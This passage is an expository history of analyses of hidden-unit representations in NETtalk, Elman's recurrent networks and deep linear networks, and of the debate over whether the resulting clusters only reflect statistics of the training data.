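Rosenberg recorded the hidden vectors for these new words. He excluded the cases in which the network chose the wrong phoneme and averaged the rest to get one vector for each of 48 phonemes. Including the errors made no significant difference. He measured the distance between two phonemes as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their vectors. The tree again had two main branches, one containing only vowels and the other only consonants, with two exceptions. The main division in the original tree did not depend on articulatory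 targets.

The smaller groups were nearly the reverse of the original ones. Vowels now grouped by articulation: those made with the tongue towards the front of the mouth, as in "Pete", "bit" and "bat", separated from those made further back, as in "lute", "book" and "boat", and each set divided by tongue height. Consonants grouped mostly by letter. The first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" formed one group because the letter *t* commonly corresponds to all of them (it stands for *sh* in "nation"). The sound *f* joined *p*, presumably because of words like "phone".

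Two changes between the studies help explain this reversal. Without articulatory targets, *b* and *p* no longer had similar outputs, and the consonants stopped grouping by sound. This suggests that the targets had produced that part of the original tree. Rosenberg also averaged the vectors differently. The first study had a separate vector for each letter-sound pair, so all the pairs with the letter *a* could form a group. In the second, each vowel sound had a single vector, averaged over every letter that can spell it. Vowel sounds could no longer group by letter, but two of them could still have similar vectors because they were spelled with a similar mixture of letters.

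### How closely the vowels matched a phonetic chart

Rosenberg next measured how well the arrangement of the vowels matched phonetics. He analysed ten vowels, leaving out diphthongs such as the one in "bite", in which the tongue moves during the sound. Factor analysis reduced the correlations between their hidden vectors to three factors, which together accounted for 68 per cent of the variance. Low vowels scored highest on the first factor, high back vowels on the second, and high front vowels on the third, though the central vowel at the start of "about" also scored high on the third.

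He then looked up standard values for each vowel's height and place of articulation (how far forward the tongue is), and fitted a weighted sum of the three factor scores to each set of values. The fitted values had a correlation of 0.96 with the standard values for both place and height. With three factors and only ten vowels, even random scores would on average explain a third of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6. But 0.96 is well above that, and both results were statistically significant.

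If the network represents the vowels in this way, it should confuse neighbouring vowels more often than distant ones. Rosenberg tested this by recording every guess the network made on the 1,000 new words. The change of targets made the test fairer than it would have been with the original NETtalk, whose output code made mistakes between similar sounds more likely. A single wrong output unit could turn the *th* of "thesis" into the *th* of "these".

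The network tended to confuse vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants. The vowel errors fell into front, back and non-high groups. A factor analysis of the errors, this time with four factors, gave correlations of 0.87 with place and 0.85 with height. Rosenberg writes that both narrowly missed significance. His figures imply probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.11 of getting fits this good by chance, which is slightly further from significance than "narrowly" suggests. The network made few mistakes, so he had little to analyse. The errors are consistent with the analysis of the hidden vectors but support it only weakly.

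### A vowel chart hidden in the spelling

The network had never received any information about tongues. Its inputs were letters and its targets were arbitrary labels, so Rosenberg wondered whether the chart could already be present in the relation between letters and sounds. He went through the 20,000-word dictionary and counted how often each of the ten vowels was spelled with each letter. These are his percentages for eight of them, rounded:

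| Vowel as in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete | 0 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| bit | 2 | 18 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| bet | 6 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bat | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| father | 33 | 1 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| bought | 42 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| lute | 0 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 51 | 0 |

(The vowel of "father" is usually written with an *o* because most American speakers also use it in words such as "hot".)

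Vowels that are close together in the mouth are often spelled with the same letters. Adding up the smaller of two vowels' percentages in each column gives their overlap. The vowels of "lute" and "book", both high back vowels, overlap by 96 per cent. Those of "Pete" and "bit", both high front vowels, overlap by 46 per cent, while those of "Pete" and "lute" overlap by only 4 per cent. However, the front vowel of "bat" overlaps much more with the back vowel of "bought" than with the front vowel of "bet".

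Rosenberg then applied the same analysis to these counts as he had to the hidden vectors. Four factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variance. He could predict the place of articulation from these factors with a correlation of 0.95, close to the 0.96 he had got from the network. The correlation for height was 0.79, which was not significant.

This calculation involves no network or training. It uses only first-order statistics, namely how often a single letter goes with a single sound. For place of articulation, these statistics reproduce nearly everything the hidden layer had seemed to add.

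The spelling counts do less well on height, and the gap is wider than it appears from the raw correlations, because the spelling analysis used four factors and the analysis of the hidden vectors used three. After adjustment for this difference, the hidden vectors explain about 89 per cent of the variance in place and 88 per cent in height, while the spelling counts explain about 84 per cent and 32 per cent. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height might require several letters at once. The letter *e*, for example, can stand for the high vowel of "Pete" or the lower one of "pet", and only the later letters show which. If he was right, a network given one letter at a time should represent height poorly, but he did not report training one. With only ten vowels, the gap could also be partly due to chance.

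### What this leaves of the discovery

Rosenberg's count shows that spelling could explain where the front and back vowels fell in the tree, even if NETtalk learned nothing from text about how the mouth produces them. Vowels with similar articulation are spelled with similar letters, and similar letters produce similar hidden vectors, which the tree groups together. The confusion data do not decide between the two explanations, because a network that only tracked spelling would also confuse vowels that share letters. Later critics made a general argument of this kind against hidden-unit analyses, but in this case one of NETtalk's own designers had found and published the evidence.

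The source of the division between vowels and consonants is less settled. The division appears even with local targets, so the output code is not needed to produce it. Rosenberg did not run his spelling check on the consonants, so his figures don't show how much of the division letter counts would reproduce. They would probably reproduce much of it, because the ten vowels in his count are almost always spelled with *a*, *e*, *i*, *o*, *u* or *y*, and consonants rarely are. The neighbouring letters should also help separate the two groups, since vowels mostly stand next to consonants.

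Training clearly produced hidden vectors that reflect regularities in English pronunciation, even for words the network had never seen. Nobody told the network, for example, that *i* and *e* often spell similar sounds. NETtalk therefore discovered features in the sense that it picked up regularities nobody had labelled. If discovery requires finding a regularity that a simple count would miss, the only candidate in Rosenberg's results is vowel height.

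Rosenberg learned from the analysis that English spells similar vowels in similar ways. As far as he knew, nobody had described this before, and he thought it might help people guess a word's spelling by sounding it out. Verschure replied to such claims that it would be more efficient to analyse the training patterns directly than to train a network on them first. That is a fair objection for the division between vowels and consonants in the original targets, which was easy to see in the table of phoneme codes. The objection is weaker for the vowel chart in the spelling because, although anyone could have found it by counting letters, the network analysis gave Rosenberg a reason to count them.

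Both trees also reveal little about what the hidden layer contributes, because they are built from averages over every context in which a sound occurs. Hidden units raised accuracy from 82 to 95 per cent by responding to combinations of letters, and averaging blurs those combinations. Rosenberg mentions a separate analysis of the letter *c* that kept the contexts apart and found regularities and subregularities even among irregular cases. Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, later applied several methods besides clustering to a related network.

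Large language models also learn from text, so studies of them face the same problem of separating sound from spelling. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) studied Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the phonemes in a word from the model's embedding of it, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. The classifier got the phonemes right for about 96 per cent of the words, against 42 per cent with random embeddings. The model also arranged vowels in a way that partly matches the standard phonetic chart, with front and back vowels at opposite ends. The resemblance to Rosenberg's result is striking, but random embeddings contain no information about spelling or sound, so the comparison with them cannot show which of the two the classifier relied on. Letter counts like Rosenberg's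 would show how much of the vowel arrangement spelling alone can produce.

A more direct control uses words with misleading spellings. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines how models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. The researchers trained a classifier only on words such as "apple" and "banana", whose first letter and first sound agree. They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour", which begins with a consonant letter but a vowel sound, and "university", which does the reverse. The classifier did well on the exceptions in all three models tested, so it could not have relied on the first letter alone. A similar test would suit Rosenberg's network, because the letter *y* spells a consonant in "yet" and a vowel in "gym".

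## Elman's recurrent network and the grouping of words

NETtalk takes in seven letters at once because a letter's sound depends on its neighbours. Words depend on their neighbours too, but Elman thought a window was the wrong way to give a network that information. A fixed-length window doesn't suit sentences of varying length. It also makes the same pattern look different when it arrives two steps late, since 011100000 and 000111000 share only one active unit. Elman instead presented one word at a time and gave the network a memory. After he trained it to predict the next word in short sentences, its hidden vectors formed separate groups for nouns and verbs, with smaller groups such as people, animals and food among the nouns.

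### A network that receives its own past

A *simple recurrent network* has an ordinary hidden layer and extra input units, called context units, that hold a copy of the previous hidden vector. Michael Jordan had already built a network that fed its outputs back as inputs. Elman fed back the hidden vector instead. Because the hidden vector has no target, training could shape what the network retained.

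For each word, the program turns on that word's input unit. The input and context units together activate the hidden units, which activate the output units. The program compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the weights by back-propagation. It then copies the new hidden vector into the context units for use with the next word. The first word has no predecessor, so Elman started the context units at 0.5.

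Elman (1995), in *Language as a dynamical system*, describes the rule for the activity h of hidden unit i at time t, which in symbols is

hᵢ(t) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + Σₖ uᵢₖ hₖ(t − 1) + bᵢ)

Here the x's are the inputs, w and u are weights, b is the bias and f is the logistic function. Without the second sum, this would be the rule for an ordinary hidden unit. Elman gave his words a local code, so the first sum is just the weight from the current word's unit. Suppose that weight is 0.5 and the bias is 0. The unit's activity is 0.88 if the previous hidden vector contributes 1.5, and 0.27 if it contributes −1.5. The same word therefore produces different hidden vectors in different contexts, and Elman warned against treating any of them as the representation of the word by itself.

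Training changes both sets of weights, but the copying is always exact. Back-propagation treats the copied values as ordinary inputs and does not carry an error back to earlier steps. The network can learn to use an earlier word if the copied vector still contains some information about it, but training does not directly correct the network for losing that information.

Elman first tried the design on a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it and the rest were random. After 600 passes, a network with two hidden units made small errors on the predictable bits and large errors on the random ones. One hidden unit was highly active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated. Networks that receive both bits at once solve exclusive-or differently, so the features depended on how the bits were presented as well as on the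 problem itself.

### Why prediction favours word classes

In prediction, the next word serves as the target, so no one has to design targets. This avoids the problem with the original NETtalk, whose targets already contained a good deal of phonetics.

The next word is rarely certain, so the best output is a set of probabilities. If a particular word comes next in a fraction p of cases, and its output unit has activity y, the average squared error is

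p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y²

which is lowest when y = p. Two words that the same words follow equally often therefore need the same output. If *man* and *boy* are interchangeable in the training sentences, error correction pushes both towards the same predictions, and similar hidden vectors are an easy way to produce them.

Hinton's network had to code 24 people with six units, while Elman's had 150 hidden units for 29 words, enough to give each word an unrelated code. The equation also shows a second reason why words can have similar hidden vectors. The context units feed what came before a word directly into its hidden vector, whether or not training has made that information useful.

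A smaller simulation shows how a network can predict a class without predicting which member will come next. Elman arranged the letters *b*, *d* and *g* in random order, then replaced them with *ba*, *dii* and *guuu*. The network could not predict which consonant would come next, but it learned how many vowels follow each one, so it could predict when another consonant was due. Its error stayed low on the output unit for "consonant" and was much higher on the unit for "high", a feature on which the three consonants differ. However, the codes for these letters were made of features, so the class was already present in the inputs and targets. Elman's codes for words did not contain this class information.

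### Twenty-nine words and 10,000 sentences

The vocabulary consisted of 18 nouns and 11 verbs, each with its own input unit and output unit. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling in templates, such as a human noun, then *eat*, then a food. It joined the sentences into an unbroken stream of about 27,000 words, which included stretches like "woman smash plate cat move man break car". The network went through the stream six times.

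In this stream a noun follows every verb, either as its object or as the subject of the next sentence. The word after a noun depends on that noun's role. In the stretch "dog move mouse mouse move book", the first *mouse* could be an object, followed by another noun, or the start of a new sentence, followed by a verb. After the second *mouse* only a verb is possible. The input is the same both times, so the network can distinguish the two cases only through its context units.

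The network was poor at predicting the exact next word. Its error fell from about 15.5 to 0.88, but turning off every output unit would have given an error of 1.0. Elman therefore calculated the probabilities an ideal predictor would give. For each word in a sentence, he found all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counted how often each possible word came next. The network's error measured against these probabilities was 0.053.

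He also computed the cosine of the angle between the output and the list of probabilities. The cosine ignores their overall size and is 1 when their proportions match exactly. It averaged 0.916, which corresponds to about 24 degrees. The network had learned a good deal about which words can follow which. But Elman gives no score for a simpler predictor that uses only the current word, so the figures do not show how much the memory contributed.

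### The tree of words

To find out how the network made these predictions, Elman froze the weights and ran the stream through again, saving about 27,000 hidden vectors. He averaged the vectors for each word and clustered the 29 means. The resulting tree in Elman (1990) has two main branches, one with all the verbs and one with all the nouns.

The verbs form three groups. *Think*, *exist* and *sleep* never take an object. Elman labelled *break*, *smash*, *like*, *chase* and *eat* as always taking one, and *smell*, *move* and *see* as sometimes taking one. These labels only approximately match his templates, which allow *break* and *move* to appear without an object but always give *smell* and *see* one.

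The nouns divide into animates and inanimates, and then into groups that match the classes in the templates:

| Group in the tree | Words | Where the templates put this class |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | man, woman, boy, girl | Subjects of every kind of verb; objects of verbs such as *chase*, and of *eat* after a large animal |
| Small animals | mouse, cat, dog | Subjects of *eat*, *move* and verbs such as *chase*; objects of *chase*, and of *eat* after a large animal |
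| Large animals | lion, dragon, monster | Subjects of *eat*, *break* and *smash* |
| Food | bread, cookie, sandwich | Objects of *eat* |
| Breakables | plate, glass | Objects of *break* and *smash* |
| Other things | car, book, rock | Objects of verbs such as *see* and *move*; subjects of *move* and *break* without an object |

Elman had put these classes into the program that generated the sentences, so in a sense he recovered what he had put in. But the network received only the sequence of words, not their classes, and all 29 words were coded as equally dissimilar. Their order was enough for the network to represent "dragon" similarly to "lion" and differently from "cookie".

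### Single occurrences and a word called "zog"

The tree shows averages, and Plate had warned that averaging itself might make words of one category look alike. Elman therefore also clustered all roughly 27,000 vectors separately. The resulting tree was too large to print, but he reports that its upper part would be identical to the tree of averages. Each word's branch divided further into its individual occurrences, and no occurrence fell into another word's branch.

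The occurrences of *boy* stay together, which is not very surprising because they all turn on the same input unit. The arrangement within each branch is more informative. With some exceptions, *boy* at the start of a sentence forms one group and *boy* at the end forms another, and *girl* divides in the same way. Occurrences at the end of a sentence group further by the words before them, but those at the start do not, because the previous sentence gives no useful information about the new subject. Elman concluded that the hidden vectors represent both the word and the context in which it occurred. A traditional symbolic program would need a separate label for each occurrence to distinguish them in this way.

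Elman then tested the trained network on a new word, *zog*. He gave *zog* an input pattern that had not appeared in training and generated another 10,000 sentences with *zog* in place of *man*. He ran these sentences through the network once, without further training. In the new tree, *zog* appeared where *man* had been, next to *boy* and close to *woman* and *girl*.

The equation for the hidden units shows that this resemblance is consistent with Marcus's later argument about Hinton's network, that training can't teach a network anything about an input unit that was never on. If *zog* used one of the two input units that Elman had kept spare, the weights from that unit would still have had their random starting values. The resemblance to *man* must then have come through the context units, and from the words before *zog*, because the network computes the hidden vector for *zog* before the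 next word arrives. After "dragon eat", for instance, a word for a human is one of the few possibilities.

Elman interpreted the result similarly, saying that in some contexts the network expects *man* or something very like it. The test shows that the memory carries information about the kind of word that should come next. It is weaker evidence that the network learned anything about *zog*. The network's weights did not change, so it would have to rely on context again the next time the word appeared. Marcus's argument implies that it would also never predict *zog*.

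### Sentences inside sentences

The short sentences had much the same structure, so they could not show whether the network could learn grammar that links distant words. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) used a grammar with relative clauses, which produces sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". *Boys* has to agree with *feed*, although *Mary chases* stands between them. *Chases* normally needs an object after it, but here its object is *boys*, so no noun directly follows. The grammar also allows relative clauses inside relative clauses, without limit.

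Elman again used a local code for the vocabulary, and the network had 70 units in its main hidden layer. In pilot runs the network failed when trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, so Elman trained it in four stages of 10,000 sentences, with five passes through each set. The first set contained only simple sentences. In the next three sets, 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the sentences had relative clauses.

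On new sentences from the same grammar, the network's error against the true probabilities was 0.177. Activating all the output units equally would have given an error of at least 1.92. The cosine between the network's outputs and the true probabilities averaged 0.852.

The network's predictions for single sentences depended on more than the previous word. After *boys*, it predicted a plural verb or *who*. After *boys who Mary*, it predicted a singular verb that takes an object. After *boys who Mary chases*, it predicted a verb rather than a noun. A table of which word follows which could not make this last prediction, because in simple sentences a noun always follows *chases*.

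Elman did not rely on cluster analysis this time, because a tree shows which hidden vectors are similar but not the order in which the network passes through them. He used principal component analysis, whose components come in order of how much the hidden vectors vary along them. Mathematically, they are the directions **v** that satisfy

C**v** = λ**v**

where C is the table of covariances between the hidden units and λ is the amount of variance along **v**. Plotting the position on one or two components after each word turns a sentence into a path.

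The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The two paths stayed apart through the shared words "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb. In the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths also differed after the first word and met once the verb had passed. On this component, information about number lasted about as long as agreement required, whereas there would be no reason to expect a mere residue of the first word to fade at the verb.

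The fourth component distinguished nouns from verbs. The plane of the first and third components separated subject nouns from object nouns, and it also separated verbs by whether they forbid an object (*walks*), allow one (*sees*) or require one (*chases*).

The first and eleventh components showed embedding. In "boy chases boy", the path starts at the lower left of the plot, moves up and to the left for the verb, and ends near the upper middle. A relative clause traces roughly the same shape, shifted to the left and slightly down, and lies closer to the noun it describes. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the second relative clause repeats the shape with a further shift.

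This code became unreliable after about three levels. The loss matters most when one clause interrupts another, because the network must then return to a subject whose verb has not yet appeared. It matters little when each new clause is added to the end. People also find sentences with several interruptions hard to follow, and Elman considered a gradual limit like this more realistic than a fixed number of slots for subjects and objects.

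Each point in these plots represents one word in one sentence, so the plots do not depend on averaging. But Elman could choose from 2,415 pairs of his 70 components, and the eleventh component accounts for less of the variation than the first ten. Some pairs would probably look orderly by chance in a handful of sentences. He reports that the embedding pattern held for every sentence of the same grammatical form, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but he gives no measure of how closely the patterns matched.

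The network also encoded information it did not need for its predictions. In the sentence with two added clauses, the correct prediction does not depend on how many clauses came before, yet the hidden vectors distinguished the clauses. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had found something similar when they trained the same kind of network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a diagram of states in which each symbol leads from one state to another. The network learned to recognise the strings perfectly, and cluster analysis showed that its hidden vectors encoded information about the whole path through the diagram. Elman notes that some of this detail made no difference to the predictions.

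### The cluster analysis as a theory of what the network knows

Elman concluded from the two studies that a word in his networks is an operation that moves the hidden vector from one place to another. The vocabulary consists of regions in the space of possible hidden vectors, and the grammar consists of the moves that the weights allow between them. In 1991 he compared this to a combination lock, in which the effect of each number depends on the numbers before it. In the usual picture of language processing, by contrast, the mind looks up words in a store and then applies rules to build a sentence out of them. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that networks could model language only by implementing a traditional symbol system. Elman offered his results as evidence that hidden vectors could carry grammatical structure in another way.

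In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, the philosopher Andy Clark (1990) considered how such results could help explain thought. A competence theory describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. It gives more detail than a mapping from inputs to outputs, but doesn't specify the exact steps a mind or machine takes. A grammar of English is the standard example. Classical cognitive scientists expected the actual processing to draw on explicit or tacit knowledge of such a theory.

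Clark reversed the order for networks. Green (1994), reviewing Clark's book *Associative Engines*, describes the procedure as training a network on the surface facts without assuming any underlying principles, then using cluster analysis or principal components to find out which principles describe its performance. Thornton quotes Clark as calling a fully interpreted cluster analysis the "nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory". In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark added that starting from a symbolic competence theory and making it the core of the explanation rests on illegitimate assumptions.

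The most ambitious reading of the hidden-unit analyses treats the tree as the theory of what the network knows, not just an illustration of what it has learned. Thornton explains that this reading was attractive because weights and activity levels seemed remote from the concepts that philosophers discuss, and a tree with branches for nouns and verbs appeared to connect the two. One could imagine building further analyses on the tree until they reached ordinary concepts and rules. Thornton came to doubt this because simple word counts produce much the same groups.

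Even without that doubt, the 1990 tree supplies only part of a competence theory, because a grammar specifies how categories combine and the tree only lists them. The 1991 paths come closer, since they show what the network carries from a subject to its verb. According to Green, Clark also cautioned against treating the statistical analyses as the real explanation, because they miss important facts about how a network changes over time. Green himself objected that the reversed procedure assumes in advance that the lowest level of explanation must be a network, which he saw no reason to do unless one already favoured networks.

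Elman was careful in describing the categories, though he used the word "discovered" freely. He called the hierarchy soft. Nouns lie very far from verbs, but *bread* and *cookie* are not far from *book* and *rock*, and some words may belong to a category only marginally. In the 1991 paper he acknowledged that his grammar captured very little of the richness of real language, and that he had not tested whether the network could generalize to new kinds of noun phrase.

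Elman's other reservation is that the network has no information about what the words refer to. *Human* and *food* are his names for groups of words that the network distinguishes only by where they appear in sentences. James McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio, and Elman accepted the comparison as entirely accurate. He suggested that a more realistic model would also receive information about the world, and that the meanings of words would develop from associations between the words and that information.

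## The objection that the groups only mirror the training data

Elman's network received only a sequence of words. In the early 1990s Nick Chater and colleagues in Edinburgh tested whether word classes could be found in such a sequence without a network. They counted which words occurred near each other, clustered the counts, and got much the same kinds of group. If counting is enough to produce the tree found in Elman's hidden units, the tree may describe the training data and reveal little about the network. Rosenberg's dictionary check had already raised this doubt about NETtalk's vowels.

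### Word classes from counting neighbours

Linguists traditionally test whether two words belong to the same category by checking whether one can replace the other without making the sentence ungrammatical. Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, turned this into a statistical test, in which two words should get similar categories if they occur in similar contexts in a large body of text. Nobody then has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

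Their text was 40 million words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared in four positions, the two before it and the two after it. This gave every word a list of 4 × 150 = 600 counts. They compared the lists using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the counts in each list with their ranks and then correlates the ranks. They then used hierarchical cluster analysis to arrange the words in a tree.

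The main branches corresponded to nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions and other standard categories. Lower down, the tree grouped countries, numbers and computer terms, and paired "finally" with "eventually" and "thus" with "therefore". Finch and Chater set aside a few items with no clear category, such as single letters, and reported that fewer than 5 per cent of the others were in the wrong branch. This test was somewhat lenient, because they labelled each branch after seeing which words were in it.

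They then replaced each word in the text with a code for its class and clustered short sequences of codes. The clusters included noun phrases, verb phrases and prepositional phrases. Words that are about equally common as nouns and verbs behaved like nouns after a word such as "the", and like verbs before a pronoun such as "him". Counting can therefore capture some of the dependence on context that Elman found in his hidden vectors.

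Finch and Chater also described each letter by the letters around it. When they allowed only two groups, the letters divided exactly into vowels and consonants. This suggests that NETtalk could have got its main division from the order of letters alone.

The method also works on much less text. Redington, Chater and Finch (1993), in *Distributional Information and the Acquisition of Linguistic Categories*, applied it to 2.5 million words of adult speech from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations involving children. Thirteen groups contained over 90 per cent of the 1,000 words, and the label of each group suited about 95 per cent of its members. Redington and colleagues argued that Elman's networks could not cope with real language because prediction becomes too difficult. This proved too pessimistic, since *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting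 Word Sequences* (2018) reports that simple recurrent networks learned complex semantic relationships from over five million words of child-directed speech.

### A tree from next-word counts

A small invented text shows how counts can produce a tree. Suppose that *man*, *dog*, *chase* and *eat* each occur ten times, and that these words follow them:

| | chase | eat | cat | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
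| man | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| chase | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| eat | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The straight-line distance between the rows for *man* and *dog* is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. All six distances are:

| | dog | chase | eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.41 | 9.80 | 8.12 |
| dog | | 9.90 | 8.25 |
| chase | | | 7.07 |

*Man* and *dog* merge first, at a distance of 1.41, and *chase* and *eat* merge next, at 7.07. With complete linkage, the two groups join at 9.90. The tree separates nouns from verbs, although the calculation doesn't use those categories.

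The result depends on the counts, however. If *bread* followed *eat* all ten times, *chase* and *eat* would be 14.14 apart, and *chase* would join the two nouns before it joined *eat*. Verbs that take different objects can look dissimilar if one counts only the words that follow them. Also counting the preceding words helps, because both verbs follow nouns. Finch and Chater counted words on both sides.

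Chater and Conkey applied this approach to Elman's own task. They trained a network with 150 hidden units on sentences from his 29-word grammar and clustered its hidden vectors in three ways. Averaging the vectors by the current word, as Elman had done, separated nouns from verbs poorly. Averaging them by the next word gave much better groups, as did clustering the change in the hidden vector that each word caused.

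Each method has a counterpart that requires no network. The counterpart of averaging by the current word is describing each word by the probabilities of the words that follow it. Chater and Conkey clustered those probabilities directly and got a tree very similar to the network's. They report similar results for the counterparts of the other two methods, which use the probabilities of the preceding words and the change in the probabilities after a word arrives. They concluded that the hidden vectors reflect the statistics of the sequence quite directly.

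This is good evidence about their network but weaker evidence about Elman's. Their network's predictions differed from the true probabilities by about 0.2, while Elman's differed by 0.05. They suggested that their local input code might explain the difference, but Elman had used a local code too. So the next-word probabilities reproduced the rather poor tree of a less accurate network, whereas Elman's tree separated nouns and verbs completely. Finch and Chater cite this work as showing that word-pair counts give "equally good clusters", which is true of the replication but not clearly true of Elman's network.

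### From the tree to the network

Thornton concluded from the Edinburgh results that cluster analyses like Elman's "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question" but reveal something statistical about the environment in which they were trained. If a network only samples a statistic, the fact that it is a network cannot explain anything important about the result. Thornton added that the evidence covered only one domain (language) and one type of network.

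The argument has three premises:

1. The hidden vectors of the trained network form groups that match linguistic classes.
2. Simple counts from the training data form the same groups without a network.
3. If the data alone produce the groups, then finding them in a network tells us about the data and not about the network.

The conclusion is that the groups are no evidence that the network discovered anything.

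Both sides accept that the hidden vectors form groups. Simple counts from the training data reproduce broad word classes well, but they fail on Hinton's held-out family facts, where the correlation between person and answer points away from the right answer. They also fail on Elman's exclusive-or stream, where the previous bit alone gives no clue to the next. Chater and Conkey trained networks of Elman's type on the same task, and the best network reduced the average squared error on the predictable bits to about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

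A critic can reply that the pattern does appear in counts of what follows each *pair* of bits, since the next bit equals the pair's exclusive-or two-thirds of the time. With enough context, some table of counts will capture any regularity in the training data. But the objection gets weaker as the counts get more elaborate, and if any count is allowed, it amounts to saying that a network trained on data learned from the data. It has force only when the counts are simple, as they were for the word classes.

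The objection's least secure step is from the data to the network. A regularity in a text need not appear in the hidden layer of every network that learns the text. Elman's network had room to give every word an unrelated code, so the fact that it did not is evidence about how it solved the task.

A table of counts also doesn't predict anything until somebody decides how to use it. Finch and Chater chose the four positions, the 150 context words and the measure of similarity. They chose rank correlation because it gave a hierarchy in line with standard linguistics, so they used knowledge of the answer to choose the method. Elman chose how to average and cluster his hidden vectors, but only prediction error shaped the vectors themselves.

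A network can also do the counting. Finch and Chater built a version of their method as a network that used Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units whenever they are active together and so in effect counts how often this happens. A second network then sorted the resulting patterns into groups.

As with NETtalk, some of the disagreement is about what "discover" means. In Elman's sentences, being a noun is largely a matter of which words can come before and after, so a network whose hidden vectors track that property has learned a feature, even if counting neighboring words could have found it too. Chater and Conkey themselves say that the network is successfully sampling the relevant statistic. Their objection succeeds against the stronger claim that the network found something a simple count would miss. A cluster tree cannot support that claim unless someone also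 clusters the counts and shows that they do worse.

### Learned features as singular vectors

For one simple kind of network, it is possible to work out mathematically how much of the hidden layer comes from the data. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies deep linear networks, whose units pass on their total input unchanged. The hidden vector for an input **x** is **h** = W¹**x** and the output is W²**h**, where W¹ and W² are tables of weights. The networks learn by back-propagation in small steps, starting from small random weights.

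If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, as they are in a local code with equally common items, learning depends on the input-output correlation matrix Σ. This table records how strongly each input goes with each output. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits any such table into a sum of simple patterns, or modes:

Σ = s₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + s₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, **v** gives every item a position on some dimension, **u** shows which properties go with that dimension, and the singular value s measures the mode's strength.

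Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The version here includes two properties, growing and having roots, that make the arithmetic simple:

| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
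| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Taking this table as Σ, the decomposition gives four modes:

| What the mode separates | canary | salmon | oak | rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (all items alike) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 = 2.65 |
| animals from plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 = 1.73 |
| canary from salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oak from rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

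The animal-plant mode exists because several properties vary together across the items, although no row of the original table is labelled "animal". Adding the modes restores the original entries. For "canary can fly" the contributions are 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, and for "salmon can fly" they are 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

The network learns each mode separately. The strength a of a mode in the network starts at a small value a₀ and follows an S-shaped curve up to s:

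a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. Learning a mode takes about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so the network learns strong modes first. If a₀ is 0.001, the network in the example takes about 3.0τ to learn what all the items share, 4.3τ to learn animals versus plants, and 6.9τ to learn the two finer distinctions. A network with no hidden layer would take between 6.9τ and 7.9τ to learn each mode, so it would learn them all at nearly the same time.

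This order of learning causes a temporary mistake. While the network is learning about animals but can barely tell a canary from a salmon, its output for "salmon can fly" rises to about 0.38 before falling back to zero. The training data never pair salmon with flying, so a running count of that pair would stay at zero. Saxe and colleagues prove that networks without a hidden layer never make such temporary mistakes. They compare these to young children's false beliefs, like the belief that worms have bones.

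The hidden vectors contain the same modes. Apart from a rotation, which doesn't affect distances, item i has the value √a · vᵢ on each mode. After training, the canary and the salmon are 1.41 apart in the hidden layer, as are the oak and the rose, while any animal is 1.65 from any plant, so a cluster analysis would separate the animals from the plants. But clustering the columns of the original table gives the same tree, with distances of 1.41 within the groups and 2.00 between them. The critics are right that in such a network the data determine the groups, and the groups are slightly more distinct in the data than in the hidden layer.

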